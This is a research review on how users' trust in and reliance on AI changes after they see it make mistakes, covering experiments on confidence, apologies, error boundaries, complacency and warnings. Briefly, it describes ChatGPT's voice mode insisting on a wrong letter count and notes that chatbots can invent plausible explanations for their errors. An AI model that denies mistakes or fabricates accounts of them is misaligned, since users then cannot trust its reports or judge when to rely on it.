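In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied how confident mistakes affect trust. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether the AI was right. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not look up the answers and had little besides the stated confidence to base their judgements on.

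For the control group, the AI's confidence was a useful guide throughout, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Another group saw ten questions like these, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary questions. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. Their judgements were also correct less often (78% against 89%), and after the five wrong answers they earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

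A third group instead saw five right answers given with very low confidence. This underconfidence reduced their bets and their trust in the AI less than false confidence did, but it cost them almost as much money. They earned only 4.2 cents per question.

In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judgements correct, up to question 40 | Judgements correct, after question 40 |
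|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

One confident mistake lowered bets by an estimated half a cent, but the drop was not statistically significant. Three or more mistakes lowered bets significantly, though more than five did not lower them further. Bets hardly recovered in the last 20 questions. After five mistakes, they were still 1.5 cents below the control group's, even though the AI had been performing well for at least 25 questions.

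People's judgement did recover. By the end, the group that had seen five mistakes judged 90% of answers correctly, almost as many as the control group, and the group that had seen nine had improved from 72% to 84%. Both groups had largely relearned how to interpret the AI's confidence, but they were still unwilling to bet on it.

Participants could bet that an answer was wrong, so a low bet reflected doubt about their own ability to judge the AI as much as distrust of it. Five misleading answers in a row give someone good reason to doubt that ability. The experiment also provides little evidence about isolated silly mistakes, except that one confident error in 60 questions seems to do little lasting damage.

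### Early mistakes and late ones

Human factors researchers describe a "first failure effect", in which the first failure someone sees has a strong and lasting influence on how they deal with the system. *Learning From the Slips of Others* lists it among the established findings on automation. If the effect holds for AI, a chatbot that makes a silly mistake in a user's first week could lose more trust than one that makes the same mistake a year later.

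In the Bayesian formula, the timing of a failure affects expected accuracy only temporarily. The earlier user, whose 95% expectation is worth 20 cases, might now see one failure and 20 successes. If the failure comes first, expected accuracy drops to 90% and then climbs back to 95%. If it comes last, expected accuracy rises to 97.5% and then drops to 95%. The final figure is the same because the formula uses only the total numbers of successes and failures.

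A lasting effect of the first failure therefore needs another explanation. Users may give later successes too little weight, as the slow recovery of bets in Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment suggests. Or they may have stopped using the system and never seen those successes. A first failure could also reasonably count for more than later ones if the user had thought the system couldn't fail in that way.

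Little direct evidence shows how the timing of a language model's mistakes affects trust. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, the confident mistakes always came after ten ordinary questions. Anthis and colleagues showed half of their participants the easiest diagrams first and the other half the hardest first, so the failures came early for some and late for others. But they used order only as a statistical control and did not report whether it affected the bids.

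### Apologies and explanations

After a visible mistake, a system can apologise, explain, promise to do better or deny that anything went wrong. Most experiments on these responses use robots. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review of all four responses that found mixed results. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective responses, and detailed explanations work better than a generic acknowledgement.

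Denying an error can be worse than making no attempt at repair, according to earlier work reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on handling robot failures. ChatGPT's voice mode similarly kept insisting that "seventeen" has three e's, and its insistence probably did more harm than the miscount alone would have done.

*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their power to restore trust after repeated failures, and that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler kind of repair. In experiments by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, none of the four repair strategies tested fully restored trust after several failures. *When Robots Say No* adds that the next failure may have come before trust had time to recover.

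For language models, the evidence is mostly about which apology people like, which doesn't show whether they would rely on a chatbot again after its mistake. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three kinds of apology from a chatbot after a user had pointed out a mistake: a stock phrase, an expression of empathy and an explanation. People broadly preferred the explanation, but they disagreed about which apology was appropriate for hallucinations. Some found the replies too long. The study had no version without an apology, so it can't show that any of the three was better than just correcting the mistake.

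It is also unclear whether trust should recover. If a mistake has rightly lowered someone's trust in a system, an apology that restores that trust without any change to the system leads to overreliance. An explanation is more useful if it is true and helps the user predict where the system will fail next. For example, the OpenAI employee's comment that voice mode ran on an older model gave people a reason to doubt voice mode without doubting GPT-6.

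The explanations that restore the most trust after an error may not be the most informative. *When Robots Say No* describes a robot navigation study in which trust recovered most when the robot blamed external factors for its failure. A company that wants its customers back has a reason to prefer that kind of explanation, whether or not it is correct. A chatbot can also make up a plausible explanation for its error, which the user usually can't check.

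## Whether seen errors teach people when to rely on AI

Seeing a mistake can be useful if it helps the user predict where the system will fail next. A user who can predict this will reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. In experiments, people learn fairly easily how often a system is wrong, but they have more trouble learning when it is wrong.

### Scoring what people learn

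To measure this kind of learning, researchers usually ask people to answer each question alone, show them the AI's answer, and let them answer again. In their review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis found that 20 worked this way. The cases of interest are those in which the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. About half of the studies used two measures based on these cases:

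relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the user switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times the user was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the user kept their own right answer ÷ times the user was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that gets 80 of them right. The user and the AI are both right at first on 52 questions and both wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 40, of which the AI has 28 right and the user 12. The user then sees the AI make some silly mistakes and becomes either warier or more discerning:

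| | Before | Afterwards, only warier | Afterwards, more discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's right answer (of 28) | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Keeps own right answer (of 12) | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| RSR | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| Right AI answers rejected (of 80) | 14 | 21 | 14 |
| Final answers right (of 100) | 72 | 68 | 75 |

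The warier user accepts three fewer wrong answers but rejects seven more right ones, so overreliance falls and total accuracy drops by four points.

Even the more discerning user would have done better by following the AI every time, which gives 80 right answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses this kind of baseline, the better of always following the human and always following the AI. A user who keeps nine right answers against the AI's advice can beat the baseline here only by rejecting no more than eight of the AI's right answers, which means an RAIR of at least 0.71.

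RAIR and RSR leave out the eight questions that the user and the AI both got wrong. This is a serious gap for oversight, because a reviewer who shares the AI's mistake sees no disagreement that would prompt a check. The measures would give no credit to a user who learned to doubt the AI on such questions. They also require a known right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models often give partly correct answers, or advice on life choices for which no clear benchmark exists.

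### Learning how often a system is wrong

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe affect their trust in it. Participants predicted whether real speed daters would want to meet again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. After 20 predictions, they saw how many they and the model had each got right, then made 20 more.

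In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, some were told that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others were told nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback screen, but only 1.4% afterwards, so the claim had much less effect once people had experience with the model.

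In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the screen showed each person that the model had got 55%, 80% or 100% of its first 20 predictions right. People followed it less after a poor score, whatever accuracy the researchers had stated. But in the second half everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of them right, so those who had seen the poor score were doubting a model that was usually right. They could hardly have doubted it selectively, because the screen showed only the total score, not which predictions had been wrong.

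Statements of accuracy can also mislead. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found that stating any accuracy made people trust a machine's predictions more, even 50%, which is no better than guessing between two options. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar analogies to help people understand a system's accuracy, but this understanding did not necessarily improve their reliance on the system or their results.

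### Learning where a system fails

To rely on a system selectively, a user has to know its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn this boundary. In their game, an AI called Marvin judges whether objects on an assembly line are defective. Players earn 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lose 16 for accepting a wrong one. They can also press "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing.

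In the basic version, Marvin is right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. Players can make money only by working out where Marvin fails, and they find out after each round whether they chose well.

One player's Marvin always failed on small circles. After an expensive mistake, the player learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The player took several more losses, until about round 45, to realise that colour didn't matter. On average, players got closer to the best possible choices as the game went on. They did worse when the boundary combined two separate patterns, and generally when the objects had more visible features.

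Players had much more trouble when the errors were partly random. When Marvin erred only within the pattern, but not every time, the share of players making the best choice rose towards 100%. When it erred on 85% of objects within the pattern and 15% of those outside it, the share stayed near 50%. The payoffs may explain part of this, because accepting an answer outside the pattern earned only 1 cent on average in the second case, instead of 4. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove spam, so the results probably overstate how well the typical player did.

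Today's language models seem closer to the harder version, since Kelly and colleagues found that failure on one question barely predicts failure on very similar ones. Users of these models learn less from each error than Marvin's players did, and unlike those players, they often don't find out whether an answer was right.

### Teaching the pattern

If people struggle to work out for themselves where an AI is reliable, developers could tell them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Some people worked alone, some with an AI, and some with an AI plus warnings about the kinds of item it often got wrong, such as a note that the model was 20% accurate on that type of item.

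Each participant saw 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items in one group where it was weak, and 1 of 5 in another.

On reviews and birds, people with the descriptions did better than people working alone. But they did not do significantly better overall in any domain than people who had the AI without descriptions. The clearest benefit was on pictures of two similar woodpeckers, a group where the AI was weak. Plain AI advice made people less accurate on these pictures than people with no AI, and the descriptions removed that harm. On satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate and could correct many of the AI's errors without being told where they were. Blanchard and colleagues summarise the study as showing better error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains, which is more than these results support.

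The fake reviews show that a correct description of an AI's errors can be hard to use. Each review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI was right on only 20% of one type, reversing its answers would give the right answer 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answers on both weak groups would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. The AI alone got 73%, and participants did worse than that on average even with the descriptions, which made no significant difference on the weak groups. People working without the AI got only 56% of reviews right, so participants who doubted it had little else to judge by, and apparently few thought of using its errors as evidence.

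*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a more active lesson on the same kind of reviews. Its 234 participants first judged ten reviews with an AI that was right on eight. Most then did a debugging exercise with eight more reviews, in which they corrected the words the AI had highlighted as evidence, said whether its verdict was right, and got feedback after each review. A control group judged the same eight reviews without the exercise or feedback. Everyone then judged ten more, with the AI again right on eight.

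The exercise didn't teach people when to rely on the AI. Among those who did it, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, RAIR from 0.38 to 0.30 and RSR from 0.64 to 0.61. Reliance dropped most clearly among people who saw the AI's worst failures first. Their RAIR fell from 0.43 to 0.29 while their RSR barely changed (0.59 to 0.61), so they rejected more good advice without getting noticeably better at resisting bad advice.

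The exercise may not have caused the underreliance. He and colleagues found no significant difference when they compared the changes in all four groups, including the control group. The session took 51 minutes on average, so tiredness could have contributed.

The exercise also made the AI look less accurate than it was. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong in the exercise, compared with a fifth in the test. Participants already underestimated the AI, thinking it got only about six in ten right, and nothing in the exercise would have corrected them. Trainers have to show more errors than usual to teach people what errors look like, so they also need to tell trainees the true error rate.

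Correcting a system may itself lower people's trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-recognition system gave it lower trust ratings than people who only watched, whether or not its accuracy changed.

### What models know and what users think they know

Users might not need to learn the error boundary if the system showed them which answers were doubtful. When a language model chooses an answer, it assigns a probability to each option, and these probabilities partly track whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text.

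*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the models' internal probabilities. Across two experiments, 301 people read answers from three older models, including GPT-3.5, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. In the paper, the calibration gap is the difference in how well people's estimates and the models' probabilities match actual accuracy, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

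People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't improve the answers. The choice of questions may account for some of the overestimation, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

The researchers then matched the wording to the model's internal probability, so that low-probability answers began with an expression of doubt. Both gaps narrowed. The smaller discrimination gap matters more here because it means people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones without first having to see the model fail.

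But this only works if the expressed doubt is accurate, and it may not be when a user asks a chatbot how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer appears in the user's message, and this extra confidence makes calibration worse. The paper recommends putting the answer in the user's message before asking for a confidence estimate, which a user can do by pasting it into a new chat.

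The way an interface shows doubt also changes what people do. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Participants could search the web or open links before deciding. Some saw no uncertainty information, and the rest saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word:

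| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the AI | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | No increase | Less confidence in own answer |
| Each reasoning step | No increase | Less confidence in own answer, less outside checking |
| Each word | Increased | |

None of the three reliably improved accuracy. People who saw a score for each step may have treated the scores as a substitute for looking things up. Highlighting individual words has a different problem, since a model can split its probability between two synonyms and still assign high probability to a false claim. The researchers wanted to test the uncertainty scores that current methods provide, so they did not select answers for the quality of their scores. These methods often give too much confidence to wrong answers.

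Sources seem to help people judge when to rely on AI more than explanations do. According to Blanchard and colleagues, experiments link citations and noticeable inconsistencies to less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. They think a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete. In one experiment they review, explanations also led people to ask fewer follow-up questions.

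The finding about inconsistencies suggests that a small visible error is most informative when it appears in the answer the reader is evaluating. If a chatbot contradicts itself in a paragraph about a drug, the reader has evidence about that paragraph and can act on it immediately. The contradiction is much stronger evidence about the paragraph than the chatbot's miscounting the letters in a word last week.

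Of the studies Raees and Papangelis examined on improving reliance more generally, seven reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. The methods that helped included making people think before accepting advice and giving them a second opinion. Almost all the studies tested people without expertise in the task, so professional reviewers might respond differently.

### Whether the lesson carries over

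Seeing an AI make an error in one task could improve a user's judgement in another if the AI has the same weakness in both. Someone who concludes from the wrong answer "seventeen" that a chatbot counts badly has good reason to check its count of coffee mugs, but knowing this won't help them spot an invented legal citation.

Bansal's players generalised from small red circles to small circles of any colour, but only within a single task. In the experiments by Biswas and colleagues and by Madhavan and colleagues, people carried over only a general level of trust to other tasks or harder trials, which doesn't help them choose which outputs to reject.

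Even a precise lesson about when an AI fails can go out of date when the developer updates the system. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal's team changed Marvin halfway through a 150-round game, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the new Marvin made no new kinds of error. If it had failed on blue squares before, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. These players did better after the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously gotten right, and they did worse than players whose Marvin was never updated. They had to relearn when Marvin was wrong, and each wrong answer they accepted in the meantime cost them 16 cents.

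The researchers measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose an update takes an AI from 80 right answers in 100 to 85. If it fixes five errors and makes no new ones, the score is 100%. If it fixes all 20 errors but makes 15 new ones, the score is 65 ÷ 80, or 81%, and nearly one in five of the answers that users had learned to trust is now wrong. Retraining methods that penalise new errors can raise the score, though pushing it very high can reduce accuracy.

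Commercial language models also get worse in places when they improve overall. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on whether their outputs met requirements such as being easy to skim. Most updates left performance stable or improved it, but in 22.9% of cases it got worse. Large drops were almost twice as likely for requirements the prompt left unstated as for those it stated. These were mostly failures to do what the user would have wanted rather than factual errors, but users who had learned what to expect from an earlier version would still have been wrong about the new one.

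Users may not know that a chatbot has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to five chatbots every day for a month. When Mistral moved its chatbot to a new interface, the chatbot's judgements of presidential actions shifted all at once, and their average distance from the other models' judgements fell by 40%. Users would mainly have noticed a renamed option.

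When people know they have a new model, they seem to start exploring again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and found that they began varying their phrasing much as new users do. The study didn't measure trust or checking. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns that people may also defer to an updated system just because it is the latest. Cabrera and colleagues suggest giving users new failure descriptions with each update, which would at least tell them the old ones no longer apply.

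## Whether seen errors make people check more

People who can't predict where a system will fail can still protect themselves by checking more of what it produces. If small errors keep people alert, seeing a system fail should make them check more. Experiments in simulated control rooms partly support this idea. After a failure, people check more, sometimes for the rest of a two-hour session. But they mainly check the function that failed, and some look at clear evidence of an error without registering it.

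### Why checking fades

In an early experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people monitored automation less well when its reliability was constant than when it changed over time. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) cites the experiment as one of several studies that link complacency to highly and consistently reliable systems. The result gives some support to the idea that inconsistent performance keeps people watching. A stray spelling mistake is a much weaker sign of inconsistency, though, because the system may still do its important work as consistently as before.

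*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains complacency as a matter of attention. It appears when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. Someone whose only job is to watch one screen should therefore be less at risk than someone who reviews AI output between meetings. Both experts and novices show complacency, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

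Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how attention could decline over time. Each correct answer raises a person's trust, so the person checks a little less. Usually nothing bad follows, which encourages the person to check even less. The more reliable the aid, the longer this can continue. A failure has the opposite effect, and the researchers expected one failure to have a much larger effect than one success.

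In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, most of them with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on gauges and graphs, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. Over time, the aided students opened fewer of the readings that were helpful but not essential. They still opened more than 90% of the essential ones, so they saved effort without losing any real protection against wrong diagnoses.

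Students' checks became incomplete mainly on the most complex faults, where they had to intervene in the system to verify the diagnosis. Students with the most automated aid were the most likely to skip that step. Similarly, a lawyer might keep confirming that every cited case exists but stop reading the judgments to see whether they support the argument.

### What one failure changes

The second experiment directly tested the effect of a failure. Its 88 students used the most automated aid, which diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair if they agreed. They also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at random. Half of them got a wrong diagnosis at the first fault. The aid was then right 5 or 20 times in a row before it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis.

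*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the researchers had told all the students that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a failure on people who have already been warned.

Among students in the long sessions, trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not, which means they skipped about a third as many. This gap lasted through all four half-hour blocks, even after most of their trust had returned.

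This checking persisted longer than in the earlier Bayesian example, where the user stopped after five correct answers. Besides learning about the aid, the students may have learned that cross-checking was a real part of the job. They may also have suspected that the researchers would test them again.

The final wrong diagnosis showed whether the extra checking paid off:

| Correct diagnoses just before | Followed the wrong one, no earlier failure | Followed the wrong one, earlier failure |
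|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Manzey and colleagues report that the overall difference is significant (p < 0.03), though Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.05. Almost all of the difference comes from the short sessions. In the long sessions, after 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. The researchers conclude that the lasting rise in checking kept people from following wrong advice, but the long sessions alone offer hardly any evidence of that. The protection may have faded, or the short sessions may have exaggerated it, and 22 people in each group are too few to tell which.

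A rise of about five points in checking could not have achieved very much on its own. Roughly,

chance of catching an error = chance of opening the decisive reading × chance of noticing what it shows.

If people notice the problem 90% of the times they open the reading, then raising the chance that they open it from 92% to 97.4% raises the share of errors caught from 83% to 88%. For a larger improvement, people would also have to notice the problem more often when they open the reading.

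People often failed to notice that the readings contradicted the aid. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary reading, but five had opened all of them. The simulation stopped at that point, and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five could not say correctly. Three recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

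The first experiment had pointed to the same problem. Of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened everything they needed to reject it. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, while students who caught the error slowed down sharply when a reading didn't fit. Manzey and colleagues call this failure "looking-but-not-seeing".

A company that measures oversight by logging whether reviewers open the source document would have recorded those 11 students as diligent. In the second experiment, too, the students who had seen an early failure opened more readings but took no longer overall to accept or reject a diagnosis. The time people spend on evidence that contradicts the system may be a better sign of vigilance than the number of items they open.

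### Checking only the part that failed

The aid in these simulations could fail by staying silent during a fault or by raising the alarm with the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues tested whether experiencing the first kind of failure protects people against the second. They trained 24 engineering students, half with an aid that missed two of ten faults and half with one that caught all ten. They warned both groups that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it.

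The students then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. One student was excluded for not following instructions, which left 23.

| | Only told that the aid might fail | Also saw it miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the alarm was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
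| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |

The difference at the first missed fault is very large, even for groups of about ten people. The warning had not protected most of the first group. After one real failure, they did almost as well as the group that had practised, so it didn't seem to matter much whether the failure came in training or on the job. In a real control room, though, the first missed fault may cause serious damage.

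None of this helped with the wrong diagnosis. Both groups opened only about 60% of the readings relevant to verifying a diagnosis, and 74% of all the students accepted the wrong one, with almost no difference between the groups. By then every student had worked through two faults the aid had missed, the second just before the misdiagnosis. They had seen that it could fail to raise an alarm, but they still trusted its diagnoses.

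The same laboratory had earlier found the opposite pattern. Students who received wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more while the alarm was silent. Bahner and colleagues infer from this that operators can tell a reliable function from an unreliable one. They recommend that trainers let people experience failures of every main function.

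Becoming cautious about the alarm but not about the diagnosis that came with it is sensible if the two functions fail for unrelated reasons. But it is also evidence against the idea that trivial visible errors will protect people from serious silent ones. If an unreliable alarm did not make students more cautious about its diagnosis, a miscounted letter is unlikely to make a user more cautious about a legal citation. The missed faults were also serious failures of a function the students depended on, so a harmless error would probably have even less effect.

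Other research found that distrust does spread. Madhavan and colleagues' participants disagreed more with an aid on hard trials after seeing it fail on easy ones. Bahner and colleagues mention an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which distrust spread between functions of one system. These results can be consistent with the others, because a person can trust a system less overall without putting more effort into checking a particular part of it.

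In this experiment, students who checked more were more likely to catch the wrong diagnosis. On the first nine faults, those who later rejected it had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. Checking may not explain the whole difference, because careful students may have been better at the task in other ways. A fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis did so even though they had opened every reading that contradicted it.

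### Recruiters with a weaker AI

Dell'Acqua tested whether people work harder with a less accurate AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters, mostly in the United States, to judge 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured adults' maths skills, so he knew which candidates were above the required level. The recruiters had to pick those candidates and say how confident they were in each choice. They earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

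He randomly gave them an AI that was right about 75% of the time, 85% of the time or always, or no AI at all. Everyone judged four applications alone, then eight more with the assigned AI, and learned after each whether they had been right. The last 32 applications came without feedback, and the results cover only these. The analysis leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

The first row below gives averages for recruiters without AI. The next three give the estimated differences from that group, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics:

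| AI | Correct decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.06 |
| 75% accurate | +3.1 points | +0.29 | +10.0 | +0.66 |
| 85% accurate | +2.1 points | +0.08 | −1.4 | +0.17 |
| Always right | +12.5 points | +0.76 | −1.4 | +0.06 |
| p-value, 75% versus 85% | 0.52 | 0.06 | under 0.01 | 0.29 |

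The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent 50% longer on each application than those without AI, which added about five minutes over the 32 applications. They did not click to open sections of the application significantly more often, so they seem to have spent the extra time on roughly the same information. In the control-room simulation, slowing down like this distinguished the people who noticed errors from those who did not. The recruiters may also have slowed down because they were unsure whether to follow an AI they knew was wrong one time in four.

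Recruiters with the better AI, whom Dell'Acqua describes as "falling asleep at the wheel", still spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI were the exception, spending longer than those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's model, in which people make the most effort when they have no useful advice, doesn't predict this. Perhaps people take longer because they weigh the unreliable advice against their own judgment.

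The evidence that this effort improved decisions is weaker. The 75% and 85% groups made practically the same share of correct decisions. The group with the weaker AI did better only on the confidence-weighted score, which ranges from 1 for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence to 10 for a correct one made with extreme confidence. That advantage is borderline, with a p-value of 0.05 after further adjustment for experience and starting accuracy. Recruiters can also raise this score without getting more decisions right, by being more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. That change would be useful, but it would not mean they caught more of the AI's mistakes.

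Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate made about 74% of decisions correctly, so they would have been about ten percentage points more accurate if they had followed it every time. They followed it on 74% of applications, so when they overruled it, they must usually have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate followed it only 53% of the time and were about as accurate as the AI alone, which means their good and bad corrections roughly cancelled out.

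If accuracy on this task were all that mattered, an employer choosing between the two systems would therefore do best to take the 85% AI and persuade recruiters not to override it. In many workplaces, other things matter too. A recruiter may also have information about a candidate that the system lacks.

The AI that was right 75% of the time raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 points among recruiters who said they had considerable experience in the field, compared with 0.4 points among the rest. The AI that was always right helped the more experienced recruiters less than the others (10.9 points versus 16.8), apparently because they insisted on thinking for themselves even when the AI had made no mistakes. The estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

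The extra effort also declined somewhat. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent 12.5 seconds more than the group without AI on the first 16 counted applications and 7.8 seconds more on the last 16. Their advantage on the confidence-weighted score stayed at 0.30, so they may simply have become quicker. The job took about an hour, and nobody knows whether the effect would last a month.

Dell'Acqua's experiment is limited as evidence about visible errors mainly because recruiters were told how accurate their AI was before they started. In the eight practice rounds with feedback, the 75% AI would on average have made two mistakes and the 85% AI about one. Recruiters got no feedback after that, so they were not shown any later mistakes. The difference in effort may therefore come mostly from the instructions. The experiment shows that people take more time over advice they know to be less reliable,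 but not that seeing mistakes has the same effect.

### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

If a sentence about accuracy can change how hard people work, developers may not need visible errors to keep users alert. Chatbots already carry notices that they can make mistakes. Evidence on whether these notices work is mixed, but they seem to work best when checking is easy.

Blanchard and colleagues review two discouraging studies. Kıyak and colleagues gave medical students diagnostic help from ChatGPT, with or without the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and the notice did not change how the students used the advice. Spearing and colleagues tried to protect people from AI-generated misinformation by drawing attention to its source. People became more sceptical of AI in general, which would have looked like a success in a survey of attitudes, but specific false claims influenced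 them as much as before.

Vicente and Matute (2026) had better results in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Their participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. The more common colour decided whether a sample was positive or negative. A simulated AI put a label above each picture. It was right on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong on the other ten, all of which had the same 40-to-60 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

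In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people recruited online read a message with or without a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors.

| Experiment | Message | Wrong advice followed | Same kind of sample misjudged after the AI was gone |
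|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and wrong | 17% | 14% |

The warnings did not make people reject good advice. On the mirror-image samples, which were about as hard to judge but had correct labels, students who had read "20% wrong" made errors 7% of the time, compared with 5% for students who had read no warning. In the second experiment, the error rate was about 6% with or without the warning. In the earlier table's terms, warned participants look more discerning, not just warier. However, most of the samples were so easy that even a very wary person would have little reason to overrule a correct label.

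The comparison between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" is less conclusive than the paper's abstract suggests. Students who read "20% wrong" followed wrong advice less often than those who read "80% correct", but the difference was not significant. The reliable difference was between "20% wrong" and no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the trials with AI.

The students who had read nothing about accuracy followed the AI's wrong labels significantly more in the second half than in the first, even though it kept repeating a mistake that anyone could see. If visible errors made people more careful, these students should have followed the wrong labels less over time. Nobody told them which labels were wrong, and they may have begun to doubt their own reading of the samples. Their errors on these samples fell again when the AI was gone.

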